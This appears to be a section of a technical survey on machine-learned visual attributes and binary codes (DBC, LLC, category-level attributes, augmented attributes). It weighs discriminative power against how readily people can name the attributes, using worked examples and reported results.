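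An easy way to make codes discriminative is to give each category its own code and train classifiers to reproduce it for all the category's pictures. The drawback, shared with the class-level table of Animals with Attributes, is that a picture gets its category's values even if it looks nothing like the category's other pictures. Rastegari and colleagues treated category membership as a good but imperfect guide to visual similarity, so in their method a picture shares its category's code unless there is strong visual evidence against it.

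*Predictable Dual-View Hashing*, which borrowed the idea from DBC, calls a bit predictable if its value for a picture can be guessed from its values for the picture's nearest neighbors. When a hyperplane cuts through a dense region of pictures, very similar pictures get opposite values and the guess often fails. When it passes through an empty region, neighbors nearly always get the same value. A wide margin is therefore a practical test of predictability, and an SVM can find one.

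The aims of DBC can be put into one formula, with the margin conditions in the form that *Predictable Dual-View Hashing* gives them. Let Bᵢ be the code of picture i and bᵢₛ its bit s, written as +1 or −1, and let d be the Hamming distance. The task is to choose codes and hyperplanes that minimize

$$\sum_{\text{same class}} d(B_i,B_j)\;-\;\lambda\!\!\sum_{\text{different classes}}\!\! d(B_i,B_j)\;+\;\sum_s \tfrac12\lVert w_s\rVert^2\;+\;C\sum_{i,s}\xi_{is}$$

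$$\text{subject to}\quad b_{is}\,(w_s\cdot x_i+\beta_s)\ \ge\ 1-\xi_{is},\qquad \xi_{is}\ge 0$$

The first sum runs over pairs of pictures from the same category and grows when their codes differ. The second runs over pairs from different categories and is subtracted with weight λ, so the total falls as their codes move apart. The last two sums are the ordinary SVM objective, repeated for every bit s. ‖wₛ‖² is small when the margin is wide, and ξᵢₛ is large when the hyperplane does not predict picture i's value for bit s.

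In 2013, Choi, Rastegari and colleagues, in *Adding Unlabeled Samples to Categories by Learned Attributes*, described the DBC algorithm as an iterative one that learns discriminative hyperplanes with wide margins. *Predictable Dual-View Hashing* spells out the steps for a related problem, in which each picture comes with a text and the two should get matching codes. With category labels in place of the text, one round goes as follows:

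1. Train one linear SVM for each bit, using the current bit values as the training labels.
2. Replace each picture's code with the SVMs' own answers.
3. Adjust the codes to suit the terms that don't involve the hyperplanes, which here means bringing classmates together and pushing categories apart.
4. Return to step 1, and stop when the codes settle.

Each step is manageable, but the procedure is not guaranteed to reach the best solution. In *Predictable Dual-View Hashing*, the starting values made little difference to the results.

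### A black swan in a two-bit code

An example with four pictures shows how a picture's code can change from the one its category started with. Two are of swans, one white and one black, and two are of crows. The features are neck length and brightness, on an invented scale. To keep the arithmetic simple, the first bit uses only neck length and the second only brightness. Each picture starts with its category's code, (+1, +1) for swans and (−1, −1) for crows.

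| Picture | Neck length | Brightness | Code at the start | Code at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White swan | 5 | 5 | +1, +1 | +1, +1 |
| Black swan | 5 | 1 | +1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| First crow | 1 | 1 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Second crow | 1 | 1 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |

The first bit poses no problem, since its SVM computes 0.5 × neck length − 1.5, which gives +1 for both swans and −1 for both crows.

The SVM for the second bit cannot fit its training labels, which group the black swan with the white one even though the black swan is exactly as dark as the crows. Its best fit is 0.5 × brightness − 1.5, which gives +1 for the white swan and −1 for everything else, so step 2 changes the black swan's second bit to −1.

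Step 3 could change it back, since the two swans now have different codes. Whether it should depends on the costs. With λ = 1 and C = 2, the second bit contributes these amounts to the total:

| | Black swan keeps its category's +1 | Black swan takes −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two swans | 0 | 1 |
| Differences between swans and crows | −4 | −2 |
| Margin term | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Violations | 4 | 0 |
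| Total | 0.125 | −0.875 |

The −1 gives a lower loss, so the black swan keeps its own code, which is now one bit away from both the white swan's code and the crows' code. A category classifier can still use the first bit to recognize the bird as a swan.

Raising λ from 1 to 2 gives more weight to separating the categories, and the totals become −3.875 and −2.875. The black swan then returns to its category's code, although the SVM still predicts the opposite.

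In this example, predictability makes the second bit easier to name. Under the original labels, the bit would have meant "swan", which only repeats the category, but once the black swan has moved, it means "white". Codes that reflect appearance are more likely to match visual properties than codes that only follow the labels, and this is the best argument for calling them attributes.

However, the example has its second property only because each bit is limited to one feature. The real method gives every bit all the features, so the second bit could also use neck length, which would separate the categories perfectly at a cost of −3.875. Every term in the formula above is a sum over bits, so two copies of the best split would score better than two different splits. Such a method therefore needs a way to make its bits differ. *Predictable Dual-View Hashing* adds a penalty for correlated bits.

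### How useful the DBC bits were

Rastegari and colleagues reported state-of-the-art results on Caltech256 with codes of only 128 bits and a linear SVM, and even better results with longer codes. DBC also outperformed the leading binary codes on ImageNet.

Choi and colleagues later used 400 DBC bits to enlarge small training sets. They started with ten labeled pictures for each of 11 categories of vegetables, dogs and other natural objects, and had learned the bits from other, similar categories. A classifier using only these bits then searched thousands of unlabeled pictures for ones with similar traits, and they added the best matches to the training set, even if those pictures showed something else.

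Average precision rose from 30.3% to 37.9%, and to 39.4% with an added search for pictures that resembled one particular example. Adding nearest neighbors instead lowered it to 21.3%. The gains varied widely by category, with mashed potato rising from 45.0% to 63.9% and greyhounds staying at 15.2%. So the bits carried visual information that transferred to new categories, as attributes should.

### Whether the bits were attributes that people could name

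The 2012 abstract ends with the claim that the codes can discover "a discriminative set of attributes". "Discriminative" refers to recognition, and the accuracy results support the claim in that sense. The abstract does not describe the attributes as "nameable" or "meaningful", or mention asking anyone to name a bit.

Two later papers with Farhadi as an author describe the same bits differently. In 2013, Choi and colleagues wrote that DBC discovers implicit attributes that are "not necessarily semantic". Kusupati, Wallingford and colleagues (2021), in *LLC*, wrote of their own newer codes that the bits do not correspond to easily interpretable attributes, "unlike DBC". Neither description comes with names or ratings from people. They can both be true if some bits were easy to interpret and others weren't, but then the question is how many, and that takes a count. (Other researchers later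 had people rate such codes.)

Choi and colleagues described the pictures selected for Dalmatians as sharing characteristics such as "dotted" and "four-legged". A weighted sum of 400 bits selected those pictures, so we can't infer from the descriptions whether any single bit means "dotted". A group of bits can pick out spotted animals together even if each bit alone seems to have no clear meaning.

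Comparing the bits with labels that people have already given to the pictures would be more systematic. The simplest measure in *Automatic and Quantitative evaluation of attribute discovery methods* is the share of pictures on which a bit and a human label agree. In the example above, the second bit agrees with the label "white" on all four pictures. But this measure can be misleading. If only 5% of the pictures in a collection show stripes, a bit that is always off agrees with "striped" 95% of the time. A bit that is on for everything except striped things scores 0%, even though it separates striped pictures from the rest perfectly and only needs to be inverted.

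*Predictable Dual-View Hashing* connected bits to human descriptions more closely by training on both pictures and descriptions. In one collection, each picture came with five sentences, and in another, of 14,340 pictures of scenes, Mechanical Turk workers had labeled 102 attributes such as "vegetation" and "camping". The method learned one set of hyperplanes for the pictures and another for the descriptions, and tried to make each picture's code match the code of its description. With 32-bit codes, the two differed in fewer than three positions after about 15 rounds. At lengths from 16 to 256 bits, they differed in about a tenth of their positions, compared with about half for unrelated codes.

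Some of that agreement arises because the training rewards it, but it still means that most of the information in these bits is also present in people's descriptions. However, a bit computed from 102 labels is a weighted sum of them, such as a lot of "vegetation", some "camping" and a little less "natural light". People could have no word for that combination even if they could describe every label in it.

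Predictability doesn't guarantee that people can name a split either. Parikh and Grauman's search already looked for the widest gap among the pictures, which is much the same criterion, and workers still found some of the resulting splits not at all obvious. A gap in feature space guarantees that the measurements differ between the two sides, but people may not notice the difference, or may notice several at once.

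### What happened with deep networks

In 2021, Kusupati and colleagues introduced LLC ("learning low-dimensional binary codes"), which used features from a deep neural network instead of simple ones. The network, ResNet50, turns a picture into 2,048 numbers, which LLC compressed to 20 bits. That is twice the minimum needed to tell the 1,000 categories of ImageNet apart, since ten bits can distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, categories.

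The training has two phases. In the first, the network learns a code for each category while it learns to classify the pictures. This kind of training makes small changes to the network by following the slope of the error, but a small change usually doesn't flip a bit, so the slope is zero. Kusupati and colleagues used a standard workaround that applies the threshold that produces each bit when the network computes its answer, but ignores it when computing the slope. In the second phase, the category codes stay fixed, and the network learns each bit as a separate yes-or-no question.

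This is close to the approach that DBC was meant to avoid, since every picture has its category's code as the target. A deep network can match that code far more often than a linear SVM on simple features. On average, 19.2 of the 20 bits were correct. If the mistakes had fallen at random, only about 44% of pictures would have had all 20 bits right, but looking up the exact code gave the right category 68.8% of the time. The mistakes were therefore concentrated in a minority of pictures, which missed their category's code by two or three bits on average. Choosing the category with the nearest code raised accuracy to about 74.5%, compared with 77% for the full network.

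Kusupati and colleagues looked for meaning in both whole codes and single bits, and found it only in the whole codes. When they grouped 50 categories by the similarity of their codes, birds were separated from amphibians, and lizards were close to crocodiles. They called this taxonomy intuitive, though not perfect. For each category, they also ranked all the others by similarity, once using the 20 bits and once using the network's 2,048 numbers. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.3, which is modest but well above the 0.005 for random codes.

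For two individual bits, an appendix to *LLC* shows the pictures on each side of the hyperplane, sorted by the network's confidence. The researchers could see no obvious property behind the splits and called them "non-interpretable", although they often found bits that made fine distinctions between closely related categories. They allowed that a deeper analysis might reveal what the bits had learned. Like the favorable judgment about DBC, this one rests on the researchers' own inspection, and nobody outside the project rated the pictures.

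The LLC paper attributes the limitations of earlier methods to their features. Those methods drew a flat boundary through simple measurements of color, edges and texture, while LLC draws one through the output of a network that has already transformed the pictures in complicated ways. This gives LLC more freedom in how each bit groups the categories. In one comparison, the paper assigns each of the 1,000 categories a random 20-bit code unrelated to its appearance, so one bit might put goldfish, ambulances and teapots on the same side. A network trained to reproduce these codes still classified 66.9% of test pictures correctly.

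A linear SVM on simple features could hardly have learned such arbitrary groupings, so requiring predictability ruled most of them out. A deep network can predict almost any grouping of categories, and predictability therefore no longer favors splits that follow a visible property. The extra seven or eight points from learned codes show that sensible groupings still help, but this gain doesn't require each bit to mean something by itself.

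Kusupati and colleagues count the lack of interpretable bits as a limitation. It affects the system's ability to recognize a category from a description or a few examples. They suggest that weak supervision or training with language might restore it.

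## Attributes designed from class labels without requiring names

People can't use unnamed attributes to describe an unfamiliar animal to a system, but they can say which familiar animals it looks like. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2013) used such comparisons instead of descriptions in *Designing Category-Level Attributes for Discriminative Visual Recognition*.

To save labor, Yu and colleagues had an algorithm design attributes from the existing labels for each picture's category. Attributes were supposed to let recognition systems cover many categories with little effort, but people still had to choose and label them. Yu calls this ironic in *Scalable Machine Learning for Visual Data*, a 2015 doctoral thesis.

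### A table filled in by an algorithm

Yu and colleagues kept the layout of the Animals with Attributes table, with one row per animal and one column per attribute, but used an algorithm to choose the numbers. They called the columns category-level attributes because each one has a single number, positive or negative, for each category.

The system trains one classifier per column. For a new picture x, the classifiers output a list of numbers f(x), and the system chooses the category whose row is closest to f(x). Yu and colleagues used this procedure's error to measure how discriminative the attributes are.

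Let ε be the average distance between a training picture's outputs and the row of its true category, and let ρ be the smallest distance between the rows of two different categories. A supplement, *Additional Remarks on Designing Category-Level Attributes for Discriminative Visual Recognition* (2013), proves that the system gets at most a fraction 2ε/ρ of the training pictures wrong. The system makes a mistake only when a picture's outputs are closer to a wrong row than to the right one. Since the two rows are at least ρ apart, the outputs must then be more than ρ/2 from the right row. Because the average distance is ε, at most a fraction ε/(ρ/2) = 2ε/ρ of the pictures can be that far away.

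Good attributes therefore put the rows far apart and are also easy for classifiers to learn. These aims conflict, because the table could give leopards and jaguars opposite values, but a classifier would struggle to reproduce them. The algorithm looks for a table A that maximizes

$$\sum_{i<j}\lVert A_i-A_j\rVert^2\;-\;\lambda\sum_{i<j}S_{ij}\,\lVert A_i-A_j\rVert^2$$

Here Aᵢ is the row for category i, and Sᵢⱼ is larger when categories i and j look more alike. The first sum rewards distance between rows. The second penalizes distance between the rows of categories that look similar, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

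Neither sum prevents the algorithm from using its best column repeatedly. It therefore designs the columns one at a time, each scaled to length 1, and lowers a candidate's score by η times the square of its overlap (dot product) with each earlier column. A higher η makes the attributes less redundant.

### Designing attributes for three animals

Take a horse, a zebra and a whale, with invented similarities of 0.5 between the horse and the zebra and 0 for the other pairs. With λ = 1, the difference between horse and zebra counts half as much as the other two differences. Four possible columns then have these scores:

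| Column | Horse | Zebra | Whale | Score alone | Score after the first column, with η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land animals against the whale | 0.41 | 0.41 | −0.82 | 3 | 1 |
| Plain against striped | 0.41 | −0.82 | 0.41 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Horse against zebra | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Same value for all | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm first chooses a column that separates the land animals from the whale. Without the penalty for overlap, it would choose the same column again, and the horse and the zebra would have identical rows. The penalty lowers the repeated column's score by 2 points, so the algorithm instead chooses a column that separates the horse from the zebra. The finished rows are (0.41, 0.71) for the horse, (0.41, −0.71) for the zebra and (−0.82, 0) for the whale. Each is 1.41 away from the other two. If the classifiers' outputs are on average 0.2 away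 from the correct row, the system misclassifies at most 28% of the training pictures.

To tell a horse from a zebra, a person would most likely think of the column "plain against striped", which scores higher on its own than the column the algorithm chose. The algorithm rejected it because it overlaps with the column already in the table. The chosen column has a 0 for the whale, even though a whale, like a horse, has no stripes. Ordinary words often overlap, so a penalty for redundancy can make the algorithm less likely to choose columns that match them.

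Raising λ also changes the table. At λ = 4, separating the horse from the zebra scores −1, which is worse than giving all three animals the same value. The supplement shows this effect in a larger random example, where a higher λ brings the closest rows nearer together.

Yu and colleagues penalize overlap between attributes rather than forbid it, which lets them design more attributes than there are categories. A table with 518 rows can have at most 518 columns that don't overlap, but they designed 2,500 attributes from 518 categories for recognizing events in videos. Mean average precision rose from 0.075 with the raw features to 0.123 with attributes computed from the same features. This gain shows the value of category labels from another collection, but not the effect of names, because the test did not include named attributes.

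### Adding an animal the system has never seen

Yu and colleagues designed attributes from 40 of the 50 animals in Animals with Attributes and used the other ten as unseen categories. For each unseen animal, ten users each picked the five known animals that looked most like it. Each pick counted as 1 and each known animal not picked as 0, and averaging these scores over the users gave a table of similarities.

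These similarities are enough to place a new animal among the known ones. For example, if a donkey's similarity is three parts horse to one part zebra, the weighted average of the horse and zebra rows in the example above places the donkey at (0.41, 0.35). A picture whose outputs fall near that point is probably a donkey.

Each user made 50 choices, compared with the 850 values in the hand-made table for the same ten animals. Yu and colleagues reported the best results so far on recognizing these unseen animals, so a system can recognize them without a name for any of its attributes.

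The people in this experiment also supplied better information than the hand-made table, because they judged how animals look, while the table includes diet and habits. Some of the improvement may come from this difference, and that part would remain if the comparisons were combined with named attributes. The method also requires someone who knows what the new animal looks like and can find similar ones among the known categories. An animal unlike any of them would get a misleading row.

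### Reading a column without a name

Yu and colleagues thought their attributes had some meaning. Every column gives each known category a value, so one can always describe an attribute by listing the categories at its two ends. One attribute has moles and Siamese cats at the positive end and killer whales and blue whales at the negative end. Yu and colleagues argued that this makes the attributes more intuitive than ones defined directly on image measurements, and that the system can use them to explain why it recognized something.

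They also thought that the penalty for separating similar categories would make attributes easier to interpret, because it keeps animals that look alike on the same side. They published three example attributes. They summarized one as small land animals against ocean animals and another as black against partly black or not black, but could describe the third only as "like rodent" against tigers and cloven-hoofed animals. They stated that not all the attributes have a semantic interpretation, but did not count how many do.

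The summaries describe the table of values the classifier was trained to reproduce, but the classifier may have learned something different. A classifier trained to separate small land animals from ocean animals could do well by detecting blue water, and would then group a mouse in a blue bucket with the ocean animals. The workers who named the 2011 splits saw how the classifier had arranged the pictures, whereas the researchers here interpreted the table.

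For columns without a clear meaning, the supplement suggests a repair called semantic projection. It starts with a pool of named attributes and combines them by rules, such as "black or white" and "black and white", to get many more meaningful columns. The algorithm would then replace each column a that it designs with the nearest meaningful one:

$$\varphi(a)=\arg\min_{a'\in\mathcal A}\lVert a'-a\rVert$$

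where 𝒜 is the set of meaningful columns. Suppose that a designed column gives the whale 0.9, the seal 0.7, the otter 0.3 and the horse −0.8. The column for "lives in water" would be (1, 1, 1, −1), at a squared distance of 0.63, and the column for "lives in the ocean" would be (1, 1, −1, −1), at 1.83. The projection therefore moves the otter from 0.3 to 1, and the attribute now has a name.

This would also have measured how much discriminative power an attribute loses when it must have a name. The algorithm scores every column, so one could compare each column's score before and after the projection. If the most discriminative columns lost the most, that would support the claim that the most useful dimensions lack names. Yu and colleagues left the idea for future work.

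### Why the hand-made list is at a disadvantage

In *Learning Predictable and Discriminative Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2015) required attributes to have the same two properties as in DBC, neither of which depends on names. A classifier must be able to predict each attribute reliably from a picture's features, and the attributes together must bring out the structure that separates the categories.

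Pictures from one category can look very different, like an otter swimming and an otter asleep on a rock. DBC dealt with this by letting a picture's code differ from its category's code. Guo and colleagues' method uses what they call intra-category locality, which takes into account how close pictures within a category are to each other. Two pictures of swimming otters should get similar attributes, but those of a swimming otter and a sleeping one can differ more.

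They reported state-of-the-art accuracy on Animals with Attributes and Caltech256. Their results and those of Yu and colleagues show that researchers can reach high accuracy without requiring attributes to have names.

The 85 hand-made attributes of Animals with Attributes have several disadvantages unrelated to being nameable, so these results don't show that requiring names makes attributes less useful.

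One problem is redundancy. The list of 85 attributes includes "swims", "water" and "ocean", which apply to largely the same animals, so it contains less information than its length suggests. *Learning Discriminative Latent Attributes for Zero-Shot Classification*, a 2017 paper, also points out that human-designed attributes are often correlated, and that few researchers had checked whether they are discriminative enough.

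Even random attributes would avoid this problem. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of the 50 animals has each of 85 attributes. Two animals then differ in 42 or 43 attributes on average, and even the closest of the 1,225 pairs will usually differ in more than 25. Because the rows are so far apart, the system can tolerate many wrong outputs. In Yu and colleagues' bound, random attributes have a large ρ, which can make up for a large ε. Hand-made attributes are likely to be easier to learn, since animals that swim tend to look alike, but two closely related animals may have nearly the same row.

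The image features matter as well, since they may capture some named properties badly and others not at all. An attribute that isn't visible, such as "hibernate", uses up one of the 85 places, and so does a visible one such as "claws" if the features are too coarse to detect claws. Better features could therefore help the named list more than a random one. The introduction to *Visual Attributes* (Feris, Lampert and Parikh, 2017) summarizes a chapter on whether attributes still help as extra information during training when a classifier uses deep features. The answer depended on how complex the recognition task was.

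The most important limitation is that the hand-made table has one label per class. In training, "spotted" therefore just divides 50 animals into two groups, as a coin toss would. The word could have added information about which individual pictures show spots, which a grouping of classes can't provide, but the table doesn't record it.

Comparing this table with designed attributes therefore means comparing two sets of groupings, of which only the designed set was optimized for the pictures and the task. To test whether nameable attributes are less useful, researchers would have to choose 85 visible properties for how well they separate these animals, label them picture by picture, and use the same features as the designed attributes. They would also have to ask people to name the designed attributes, since some may have good names.

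### Keeping the named attributes and adding others

A designer who wants names for some purposes can keep the hand-made list and add unnamed attributes to capture what it misses. Farhadi and colleagues had added random splits, chosen without regard to the named attributes. In 2012, *Augmented Attribute Representations*, by Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert, proposed learning the extra attributes specifically to capture what the named ones missed.

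They explain the idea with three animals and five named attributes:

| | Black | Grey | White | Stripes | Carnivore | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | free |
| White tiger | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | free |
| Elephant | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | free | free | free |

Zebras and white tigers differ in only one named attribute, so a single wrong detection can make a classifier mistake one for the other. If any two categories should differ in at least three attributes, two unnamed attributes, b₁ and b₂, must both take different values for zebras and white tigers. The elephant already differs from both in at least four attributes, so its values for b₁ and b₂ can be chosen for another purpose.

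That other purpose is to preserve information about the picture. The method uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses its input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from the code. Part of the code is fixed here. If xᵢ holds the features of picture i, aᵢ its named attributes and bᵢ its unnamed ones, the method minimizes

$$\sum_i\lVert x_i-U_Aa_i-U_Bb_i\rVert^2+\mu\Big[\sum_{i\sim j}d_{ij}^2+\sum_{i\sim j,\;i\not\sim k}\max\{0,\,C+d_{ij}^2-d_{ik}^2\}\Big]$$

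together with a penalty for large weights. The matrices U_A and U_B rebuild the features from the two parts of the code. Because the method can't change aᵢ, it gains most by storing in bᵢ whatever aᵢ leaves out.

The part in square brackets needs category labels, because i and j are pictures from the same category and k is from a different one. Here d is the distance between complete codes, and μ sets the weight of the bracketed part. The first sum keeps pictures from the same category close together. The second adds a penalty when the squared distance from i to k does not exceed the squared distance from i to j by at least C. In the table, two zebras have identical codes, and a white tiger is at a squared distance of 1 from them on the named attributes alone. With C = 3, the penalty is 3 + 0 − 1 = 2. Adding b₁ and b₂ raises the squared distance to 3, which removes the penalty.

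### How much the unnamed attributes added

Sharmanska and colleagues trained detectors for the 85 named attributes on 24,295 pictures of 40 animals. They then added 10, 20, 50 or 85 unnamed attributes, which they learned from only 2 to 30 pictures of each of ten new animals. To recognize a new picture, the system looked up the three training pictures with the closest codes.

The researchers published the accuracies as curves and described them in words. Adding 10 unnamed attributes learned without category labels improved accuracy only very slightly. Adding 50 was clearly better than using the named attributes alone. With 85, the gains leveled off when there were few training pictures but kept growing as more became available. Using the category labels usually improved accuracy further, even with few unnamed attributes, although in some cases with 20 or 50 it made no difference. Settings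 such as μ strongly affected the results, and the researchers warned that a handful of examples is a poor basis for choosing them.

Adding ten attributes had only a small effect, and Sharmanska and colleagues concluded that the 85 named attributes were already quite discriminative. If the named list had been missing a few crucial distinctions, ten well-chosen attributes could have supplied them.

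Mixed codes were also clearly better than unnamed attributes learned without the named ones, but this could be due to training data and code length rather than the information in words. The detectors for the named attributes had learned from 24,295 pictures, and the unnamed attributes from at most 300. Attributes designed by Yu and colleagues' method from the same 40 animals would have had the same extra training data without any names. The mixed code also had 85 more dimensions.

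The design makes the unnamed attributes unlikely to repeat words on the list, but they could match a word that the list lacks. In the table above, b₁ and b₂ could easily stand for "has hooves". Sharmanska and colleagues accepted that the extra attributes might not be interpretable and did not ask anyone to name them. So the gains show that the 85-word list was incomplete, but not that English lacks words for the extra attributes.

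*A Joint Learning Framework for Attribute Models and Object Descriptions* (Mahajan, Sellamanickam and Nair, 2011) had mixed the two kinds of attribute in another way, by learning the attribute classifiers and the categories' attribute values together. According to *Improving Semantic Embedding Consistency by Metric Learning for Zero-Shot Classification* (2016), the aim was to make undetectable and redundant attributes discriminative while keeping the useful semantic ones. For example, "hibernate" might start with the values that people gave it and end up with values that suit the pictures better. The attribute would then be more useful, but its old name would be wrong. Sharmanska and colleagues avoid this problem because they never alter the named attributes.

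### Which benefits of names survive the mixture

If the detectors for its named attributes are accurate, a system that mixes named and unnamed attributes can still support keyword search and dialogue with users. It can also help police who have only an eyewitness's description of a suspect, a use that Feris and colleagues mention. Sharmanska and colleagues expected methods for describing pictures in words to work in such a system too, but they did not test this.

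The system can also still recognize a new animal from a description alone, but the unnamed attributes don't help. Nobody can state the animal's value for b₁ in words, so the system has only the 85 named attributes until it gets pictures. It can then use unlabeled pictures to learn unnamed attributes that preserve information the named ones leave out, and labeled pictures to learn ones that separate the new categories. Sharmanska and colleagues presented this gradual transition as a main advantage of their approach.

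The lack of names does more harm to explanations, because the system learns unnamed attributes mainly for categories that are hard to distinguish by the named ones, and users are most likely to ask for a reason in those cases. For a picture of a zebra, the system can report that the animal is black and white and has stripes. If the user asks why it isn't a white tiger, the only named evidence is that the animal is not a carnivore, which is hard to see in a photograph. The rest of the evidence is in the unnamed attributes b₁ and b₂.

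## How many discovered attributes mean something to people

Yu and colleagues and Sharmanska and colleagues accepted that some of their attributes might mean nothing to people, but they didn't count how many. Liu and colleagues at the University of Queensland tried to do so for binary codes in two papers from 2016. In the first, *Automatic and Quantitative evaluation of attribute discovery methods*, they generated 32 attributes with each of five methods. They asked people whether the pictures on the two sides of an attribute showed a consistent visual concept, and compared the answers with an automatic metric.

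The researchers hoped the metric could replace human judges. At two minutes per attribute, one person needs 320 minutes to check the 160 attributes from five methods, and must start again with every new method. The metric took 35 seconds per collection of pictures.

### The five methods

PiCoDes and DBC learn from category labels. The other three are hashing methods that don't use labels, so they show what kind of bits emerge without training to separate categories.

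Locality-sensitive hashing draws its hyperplanes at random, so one bit carries very little information about a picture. But Weiss, Torralba and Fergus explain in *Spectral Hashing* that as the number of random bits grows, the Hamming distance between two codes more closely tracks the distance between the pictures in feature space. A long code can therefore work well for search even if no single bit means anything.

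Spectral hashing, the method that Weiss and his co-authors propose, tries to give similar pictures similar codes with far fewer bits. If yᵢ is the code of picture i, with bits written as +1 or −1, the method minimizes

$$\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2,\qquad W_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/\epsilon^2\right)$$

The weight Wᵢⱼ is close to 1 for pictures that lie near each other in feature space, so giving them different codes adds a large penalty. Each bit must be on for half the pictures, and the bits must be uncorrelated. Even for one bit the exact problem is NP-hard, so the method approximates a solution by fitting a box around the data and cutting the longest directions first. It can also cut one direction several times. If that direction is brightness, the first bit separates dark pictures from bright ones, but the second separates very dark and very bright pictures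 from those in between. A person who looks at examples of the second bit may well see no pattern.

In *Iterative Quantization*, Gong and Lazebnik (2011) treat the possible codes as the corners of a cube. Their method reduces the features to a few principal directions, then rotates the data so that the pictures lie as close as possible to the corners. It starts from a random rotation and alternates between assigning each picture to its nearest corner and finding the best rotation for those assignments.

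Liu and colleagues ran all five methods on three collections: the objects that Farhadi and colleagues had labeled with 64 attributes, the 14,340 scene pictures with 102 attributes, and Animals with Attributes, which has 85.

### Measuring the distance from human labels

Parikh and Grauman described a split by the weights of its hyperplane. Liu and colleagues described an attribute by its list of yes/no answers on the test pictures, which let them compare any method's output directly with human labels. They kept the 2011 hypothesis that attributes people understand lie close to one another, so they treated an attribute as less meaningful the farther it was from the human labels.

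They computed this distance in two ways. In the following invented example, people have labeled four pictures as "patterned" or not and "brown" or not, and an algorithm has discovered two more attributes.

| | Zebra | Leopard | Lion | Polar bear | One-to-one distance | Convex distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human label "patterned" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Human label "brown" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | | |
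| First discovered attribute | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second discovered attribute | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

The one-to-one distance pairs each discovered attribute with a different human label, starting with the pair that agrees on the most pictures, and counts the disagreements. The first discovered attribute differs from "patterned" only on the lion. The convex distance instead measures how closely a weighted average of several labels can match the attribute. The equal average of "patterned" and "brown" is ½, 1, ½ and 0, with a squared error of ¼ + ¼ = ½.

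Both are versions of one formula:

$$\delta=\frac{1}{K}\min_{R}\lVert AR-B\rVert_F^2$$

The columns of A are the human labels, and the columns of B are the K discovered attributes. R holds the weight of each label in rebuilding each attribute, and ‖·‖²_F is the sum of all the squared errors. For the one-to-one distance, R can only pair attributes with labels. For the convex distance, the weights for each attribute must add up to 1 and can't be negative. (Liu and colleagues motivate the idea of rebuilding attributes with the remark that blue is neither green nor red. That example needs negative weights, so the convex distance can't express it.)

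The second discovered attribute is far from both labels, so the metric would class it as close to noise. But if the leopard and the polar bear are the two animals facing left, anyone could see that and name it. The attribute would then get a bad score only because nobody had put "facing left" on the list.

### Turning a distance into a score

A distance of 1.5 means little by itself, so Liu and colleagues calibrated it. They divided the human labels into two groups and used the first group as the reference. The second group stood in for a perfectly meaningful set of discovered attributes. They then added random attributes to the second group until its average distance from the reference matched that of the set they wanted to score. If the second group has m labels and the match takes g random attributes, the score is

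$$\gamma=\left(1-\frac{g}{m+g}\right)\times100=\frac{100\,m}{m+g}$$

The final score is the average of the scores for the two distances. DBC scored 19.8 on the objects, which gives g/m = 80.2/19.8, or about four random attributes for every meaningful one. If the second group had 32 labels, adding about 130 random attributes would lower its score to DBC's level.

The score is calibrated using only averages, so it can't establish that a fifth of the DBC attributes were meaningful, although Liu and colleagues do relate it to the percentage of meaningful attributes in a set. Suppose human labels have an average distance of 10 and random attributes 50. A set in which one attribute in five is at 10 and the rest are at 50 has an average of 42 and scores 20. A set in which every attribute is at 42 also scores 20, although none of its attributes is close to any label.

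### What people answered

Judgments from people don't depend on an existing list. Liu and colleagues collected more than 100 responses from staff and students at their university, in fields from chemical engineering to classics. In each response, a person looked at positive and negative pictures for eight randomly chosen attributes and said whether each attribute's pictures represented a consistent visual concept. The table gives the percentage of yes answers for each method, next to the metric's score.

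| Method | Objects, people | Objects, metric | Scenes, people | Scenes, metric | Animals, metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locality-sensitive hashing | 0% | 3.4 | 0% | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Iterative quantization | 20% | 8.8 | 22% | 16.6 | 42.6 |
| Spectral hashing | 34% | 23.7 | 25% | 23.2 | 86.9 |
| DBC | 32% | 19.8 | 30% | 24.5 | 60.0 |
| PiCoDes | 71% | 81.2 | 43% | 70.5 | 75.7 |

Liu and colleagues did not collect human ratings for the animals because they thought rating them would require knowledge of zoology. This seems overcautious, since the question is whether pictures look consistent.

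The zeros for random hyperplanes provide a useful baseline that the 2011 study lacked. Here people could say no, and for random hyperplanes they always did, so the yeses for the other methods are not just politeness or a habit of finding patterns everywhere.

The study collected only 100 responses of eight answers each, however. If those 800 answers were spread evenly, each method received about 80 on each collection, which gives a margin of error of roughly ten points on each percentage. The gap between PiCoDes and DBC on the objects is far too large to be chance, but the 13-point gap between them on the scenes could be, and the order of DBC and spectral hashing is uncertain.

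Each attribute also received only two or three answers, too few to judge attributes individually. DBC's 32% on the objects could mean that everybody accepted about ten of its 32 attributes and rejected the rest, or that about a third of the people who saw each attribute accepted it.

People also didn't have to name the concept. Two people could both answer yes while thinking of different concepts, or because they saw a resemblance that neither could describe. They could also count a category as a concept. If all the positive pictures showed cars, "cars" was a good reason to say yes, whereas Parikh and Grauman had told their workers not to name objects. So an attribute could get a yes in this study more easily than it could get a name in the 2011 study, at least if it followed the categories.

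### What this does to a simple trade-off

Attributes trained to separate categories are not necessarily less meaningful to people. PiCoDes is trained only for accurate classification, yet its attributes ranked first for meaning on both collections. The DBC results fit a tradeoff between recognition and meaning fairly well, since people saw no consistent concept in about two thirds of the cases.

The hashing methods don't fit it either. Bergamo and colleagues had found locality-sensitive hashing (random hyperplanes) and spectral hashing less accurate than PiCoDes for recognition. The attributes from both methods were also less meaningful to people.

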